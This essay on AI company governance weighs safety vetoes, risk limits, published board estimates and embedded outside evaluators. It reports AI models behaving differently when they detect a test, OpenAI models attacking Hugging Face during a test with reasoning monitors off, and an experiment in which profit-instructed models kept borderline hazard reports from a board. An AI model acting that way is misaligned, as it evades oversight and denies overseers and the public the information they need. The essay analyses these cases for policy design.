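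Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, divides a company's regulation of itself into choosing principles, applying them and monitoring failures. He rates Anthropic highly on the first two. In 2023 it published the first policy that tied safety tests to a model's capabilities, and two rivals adopted similar policies within months. Monitoring is its weak point. At Enron, Lehman Brothers and FTX, insiders knew about the trouble well before outsiders did. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment, and that it may lose visibility into its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. The trust's power to replace directors is of little use if the trustees don't find out that something has gone wrong.

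### An eight-week delay

Suppose a company's engineers estimate a 0.4% chance that a finished model will cause a serious incident, such as an attack that shuts down a country's power grid. Eight more weeks of work would cut the chance to 0.1% but cost $2 billion in lost sales. The delay would cut the risk by 0.3 percentage points, so on average it is worth 0.3% of the damage an incident would do.

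| Damage from an incident | Value of the delay | Value minus the $2 billion cost |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $1.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |
| $667 billion | $2 billion | 0 |
| $1 trillion | $3 billion | $1 billion |

Nobody knows whether such an attack would cost $500 billion or $1 trillion. A board with an ordinary balancing mandate can assume the lower figure and release the model, or assume the higher one and wait. Delaware's safe harbour would protect either decision if the directors were informed and disinterested. A mandate can limit the board's discretion in at least five ways.

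### A safety body with a veto

> The Safety Board shall protect the public from serious harm by the company's models. It shall not consider the company's revenue. The company shall not release a model without the Safety Board's written consent.

The last sentence is easy to enforce because a judge who knows nothing about AI could check whether the written consent exists and stop a release if it doesn't. OpenAI's safety committee has a similar power, though the contract behind it is secret.

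In the example, the Safety Board would insist on the delay however much or little damage an incident might do. Suppose that, eight weeks later, a further eight-week delay would cost another $2 billion and cut the chance of an incident from 0.1% to 0.08%. Even if an incident would do $1 trillion of damage, that reduction would be worth only $0.2 billion, but the Board would have no reason to stop because it may consider only danger. A time limit would help. The veto could lapse after 60 days unless the Board renewed it with fresh reasons, which could include harm to people who need the model.

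A veto over releases also comes too late to prevent harm during training or testing. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so the clause should cover tests and internal use as well.

### A fixed order of goals

> The directors shall first protect the public from serious harm. They shall pursue profit only in ways that do not increase the risk of such harm.

Taken literally, the clause would forbid the release even after the delay, because a 0.1% chance is still more than none. Directors who want to stay in business will therefore read "serious harm" or "risk" loosely, much as a British bank regulator with a ranked mandate could postpone a rule by deciding that banks were safe enough. The clause works best as a limit on the reasons directors may act on. If they recorded lost sales in the minutes as their reason for an early release, that would prove a breach, although they would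 soon learn to leave such reasons out.

Ranking the goals is more useful when the board has several options. Suppose it could sell the model only to vetted customers for the eight weeks, which would hold the chance of an incident at 0.1% and lose only $0.5 billion in sales. This is as safe as a full delay, so the board should decide by the second goal and choose the limited release.

### A maximum level of risk

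> The company shall not release a model that has more than a 0.2% chance of causing a serious incident within a year. A serious incident is one that kills more than 100 people or causes more than $10 billion in damage. An evaluator whom the company neither chooses nor pays shall estimate that chance.

Under this wording, the company in the example has to wait because the chance of an incident is 0.4%, whatever the directors think an incident would cost. If the true cost were $500 billion, the delay would waste $0.5 billion, which is the price of a rule that nobody can argue with. The rule also gives a company no reason to improve a model that barely passes. At 0.19%, it could release the model even if one more cheap week of work would halve the danger.

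The companies' own policies are much vaguer than this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them, or promised only that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development.

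A company that matched the highest score among the twelve on each criterion would score 54% overall, so all of them could do much better by copying one another. The scores cover only the companies' written policies, some of which have changed since they were scored.

### Balancing in public

> Before releasing a model, the board shall record its estimates of the cost of delay, the chance of a serious incident with and without the delay, and the damage an incident would do. It shall publish these estimates and each director's vote within 90 days.

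The board in the example could still decide either way, but if it released the model, the directors would have to sign a damage figure below $667 billion. That would be awkward at a company that had warned legislators about far larger catastrophes. Insurers or economists could also offer their own figures.

Outsiders currently have almost nothing to examine. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed when it doesn't have to publish much. A first step would be for OpenAI's first yearly report on its mission to disclose when and how its safety committee delayed models, as Not For Private Gain proposes.

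Boards could defeat this design with bland language or with figures calculated after the decision. Publishing votes might also lead directors to settle their differences in private and then vote together. Some estimates would help attackers, so a regulator might have to receive the full version while the public gets a summary.

### Choosing the safety directors separately

> The Trust shall appoint two safety directors, each for a single six-year term. Only the Trust may remove them, and only for misconduct or neglect of duty. Their pay shall not depend on revenue or the share price. The company shall not release a model without the consent of at least one safety director.

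This wording changes who decides and what they stand to gain, but leaves the standard as vague as before. The two safety directors in the example could still reasonably disagree about whether to wait, but they would not lose money by waiting, and managers could not dismiss them for it.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites research on foundation-owned companies that gives this approach some support. The research suggests that profit is less likely to take over when a foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers, and that these companies flourish when the directors think of themselves as "virtual owners". According to the chapter, Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to come to feel this way because they serve one-year terms. That is one reason to prefer six-year terms, and limiting directors to a single term means they have no reappointment to protect.

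*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors should test whether the power to pause a release still holds after the company misses a revenue target. This would also be a good test of safety directors. Directors who have asked for delays only in profitable quarters have not shown that they are independent.

### Getting the risk estimate down

A maximum level of risk is only as good as the estimate compared with it. Suppose the 0.4% in the example comes from multiplying three guesses: a 20% chance that a capable attacker tries to use the model, a 20% chance that the attacker gets past the safeguards, and a 10% chance that the attack then succeeds. If the board can persuade the evaluator that the safeguards would fail only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to 0.2% and the company can release the model at once. Even if the true risk were 0.4%, 249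 out of 250 such releases would cause no incident, so the outcome would be unlikely to show that the lower estimate was wrong.

The board could also get around the rule by asking five testers to estimate the risk and citing the lowest figure. It could release two versions of the model, each with a 0.2% chance of an incident, so that each complies on its own. Or it could count only the risk that its model adds to a rival's. If the rival's model already created a 0.3% chance of the same attack, the board could say that its own added only 0.1 percentage points. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and pointed out that this could let the whole industry lower its standards.

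A dispute about a different number shows how slightly a company would need to shade a figure to stay under a threshold. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's wording may well have been accurate. But if a rule had taken effect at two, whether it applied would have depended on a difference too small for anyone to measure.

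Better drafting can close some of these gaps. One limit could cover all the models a company releases in a year, so that the company gains nothing by splitting a release. The rule could also use the top of the evaluator's range. If the range ran from 0.1% to 0.5%, the board would have to use 0.5%, which would give it a reason to pay for research that narrowed the range. Using the top of the range makes the rule stricter, so legislators would need to allow for that when choosing the limit.

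Evaluators could also test a company's judgement on events that happen often. If the company predicts that attackers will get past its filters ten times in a quarter, and they do so forty times, evaluators would have good reason to raise its estimate for rare disasters too.

### What reaches the board

Directors can't weigh a danger they never hear about. As companies give more routine work to AI models, those models may increasingly sort the reports that reach the board. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether an instruction to pursue profit changes what the models pass on.

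An MIT researcher named So had eight language models from eight developers act as a financial assistant at an invented maker of cleaning products. In each run, a model read one of three documents, each with an ambiguous warning and a reassuring comment from one of the company's experts. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters. In some runs, the model received no objective. In others, it read that its primary objective was to maximise profitability, along with a warning not to miss material risks. A third version added the costs of both needless alarms and missed hazards. So ran each combination of model, document and instructions 50 times, for a total of 3,600 runs.

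| Objective | Runs in which the model recommended telling the board |
|---|---|
| None | 74.4% |
| Maximise profitability | 60.5% |
| Maximise profitability, with the costs of both kinds of mistake | 66.0% |

Under the plain profit objective, about 139 more of every 1,000 such reports would not reach the board. More than 99% of runs included an acknowledgment of the danger, but the share that used financial reasoning to dismiss it rose from 24% to 36%.

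A second experiment tested a dual objective. It measured how often four models accepted the expert's reassurance across 3,240 runs. Compared with no objective, a profit objective raised the acceptance rate by 8.3 percentage points, "profit plus safety" by 6.4, and safety alone by 0.6. The increase for the dual objective narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, and it is not statistically distinguishable from the increase for profit alone. Still, there is little sign that adding safety to the instruction undid the effect of profit.

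The result may not hold for the AI models that companies use now. Two of the eight models in the main experiment shifted by more than 15 points, but three hardly shifted. All eight are much less capable than today's best models, and in a small follow-up, the model that had shifted most almost stopped shifting when it reasoned for longer. Every model reported the danger when it was clear.

The models were also not clearly wrong to keep quiet. In the document about accidents, the safety coordinator noted that four was below the company's threshold of five for telling the board, although another policy called for reports on worrying trends. So the experiment shows that a profit objective changes borderline judgements, but not that it makes them worse. It also isn't evidence of how human managers behave. Even so, a cautious company would keep any assistant with a profit objective away from its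 safety reports and give its safety committee the originals.

Some information never reaches a report. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that the software that monitors its models' reasoning was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with "employee-like access", check whether the company kept its safety promises, and report incidents. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

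Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six staff have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But Boero stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company cannot veto their reports.

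A company's power to redact can cover much of the evidence behind an outside assessment. On 5 November METR published its conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what that evidence implies.

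OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which do not let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

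Transluce has six weeks with a handful of OpenAI's models, which it describes as "not comparable" to an employee's access. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the most dangerous ones. However, it will give its complete findings to the foundation's safety committee and can take disputes there directly. That could be the most valuable term in the agreement, because it gives the committee a source of information that managers do not control.

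Critics think the access is too limited. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, which would probably deter most people with something to report. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

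Apollo's team of six has four months for its pilot with OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work, and Apollo has already used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's restrictions on access may leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding.

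Evaluators also need money. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Anthropic, 2026, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*). METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it free use of their models (METR, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*).

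Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Comparing METR to a bank supervisor is indeed misleading, since a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. But Gyges goes too far, because an evaluator can tell the public a good deal before it is expelled, and the expulsion would itself be a warning.

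A law could remove most of the objections. It could pay evaluators from a levy on AI companies, give them fixed terms, and let them speak to any employee in confidence. A company could object to a passage in a report within 30 days, but a regulator with the full text would decide whether the passage stayed in, so the company could not redact or delay anything on its own.

### Who can sue or step in

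Someone also has to be able to act on what evaluators find. Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which has a stated aim but no beneficiaries who could sue. As *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains, whoever sets up such a trust must name someone to enforce it, and a court will appoint someone if they don't. Anthropic gave this enforcement power to itself and its large shareholders. It could also give it to a public official, or to an organisation that owns no shares and has a mission to reduce AI risks.

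Another option is to give attorneys general the kind of role at all advanced AI companies that California's attorney general has at OpenAI. An attorney general could ask a judge to stop a release that broke a specific clause, such as one requiring written consent or limiting risk. Attorneys general are usually elected politicians, and one might use this power against a company for unrelated reasons. Restricting lawsuits to clear breaches would reduce that danger. It would also make cases easier to decide, because judges can compare a risk estimate with a limit much more easily than they can review a decision that balances safety against profit.

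Letting any member of the public sue, as the Endangered Species Act does, would allow people who own no shares to go to court. But it would also let a company pay for lawsuits to slow down a rival. A more modest rule would let anyone with evidence petition the regulator, require the regulator to answer within 14 days, and let a court review a refusal. A numerical limit would help here too, because the court could hold the regulator to it.

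The remedy must be fast and large enough to matter. California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own safety policy, as Stelling and colleagues note, while the eight-week delay in the example would cost $2 billion. A lawsuit that took a year, as MPower's nearly did, would end long after those eight weeks. A regulator or attorney general might therefore need the power to order a two-week pause, with a judge's approval required for anything longer. At the example's rate, a mistaken two-week pause would cost the company $0.5 billion, so officials should have to give their reasons in writing.

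Companies also must not be able to delete these rules quietly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. The Future of Life Institute reports that xAI was still calling itself a benefit corporation in court a year later. Changes to a safety clause should require public notice and the consent of someone outside the company.

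### Matching the designs to overseers

Company boards can't avoid balancing safety against profit, because they have to run a business. For everyday decisions, they should do this in public and record their estimates and votes. For the gravest dangers, they need a maximum level of risk set by someone else. The main objection is that a company that accepted such a limit alone might lose its market to a rival without one, in which case the public would be no safer. This is a good reason not to rely on companies to adopt limits voluntarily, but it has little force against a law that covers every company.

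Trusts and foundations that appoint directors are better suited to a single safety mandate, with a veto and the power to choose safety directors. They don't have to make a profit, so they have little need to balance safety against it. OpenAI's foundation is an awkward case because it owns about a quarter of the company. It would do well to separate the people who manage that stake from those who hold the veto. The objection to this arrangement is that nobody elected the trustees. If they refused a model that would help millions of patients, they would be making the sort of choice that Tucker wants to leave to politicians. A veto that lapses would reduce this problem but not solve it.

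Regulators should enforce a maximum level of risk chosen by the legislature, and leave promoting the industry to another department. They could have a secondary goal of avoiding needless delay, with a deadline for each decision. The hardest objection is that nobody can yet reliably tell a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from a 0.4% chance, so a numerical limit might seem more precise than it is. Legislators could begin by limiting things testers can count, such as how many of 1,000 attempts to misuse a model get past its safeguards, and revise the limits every year.
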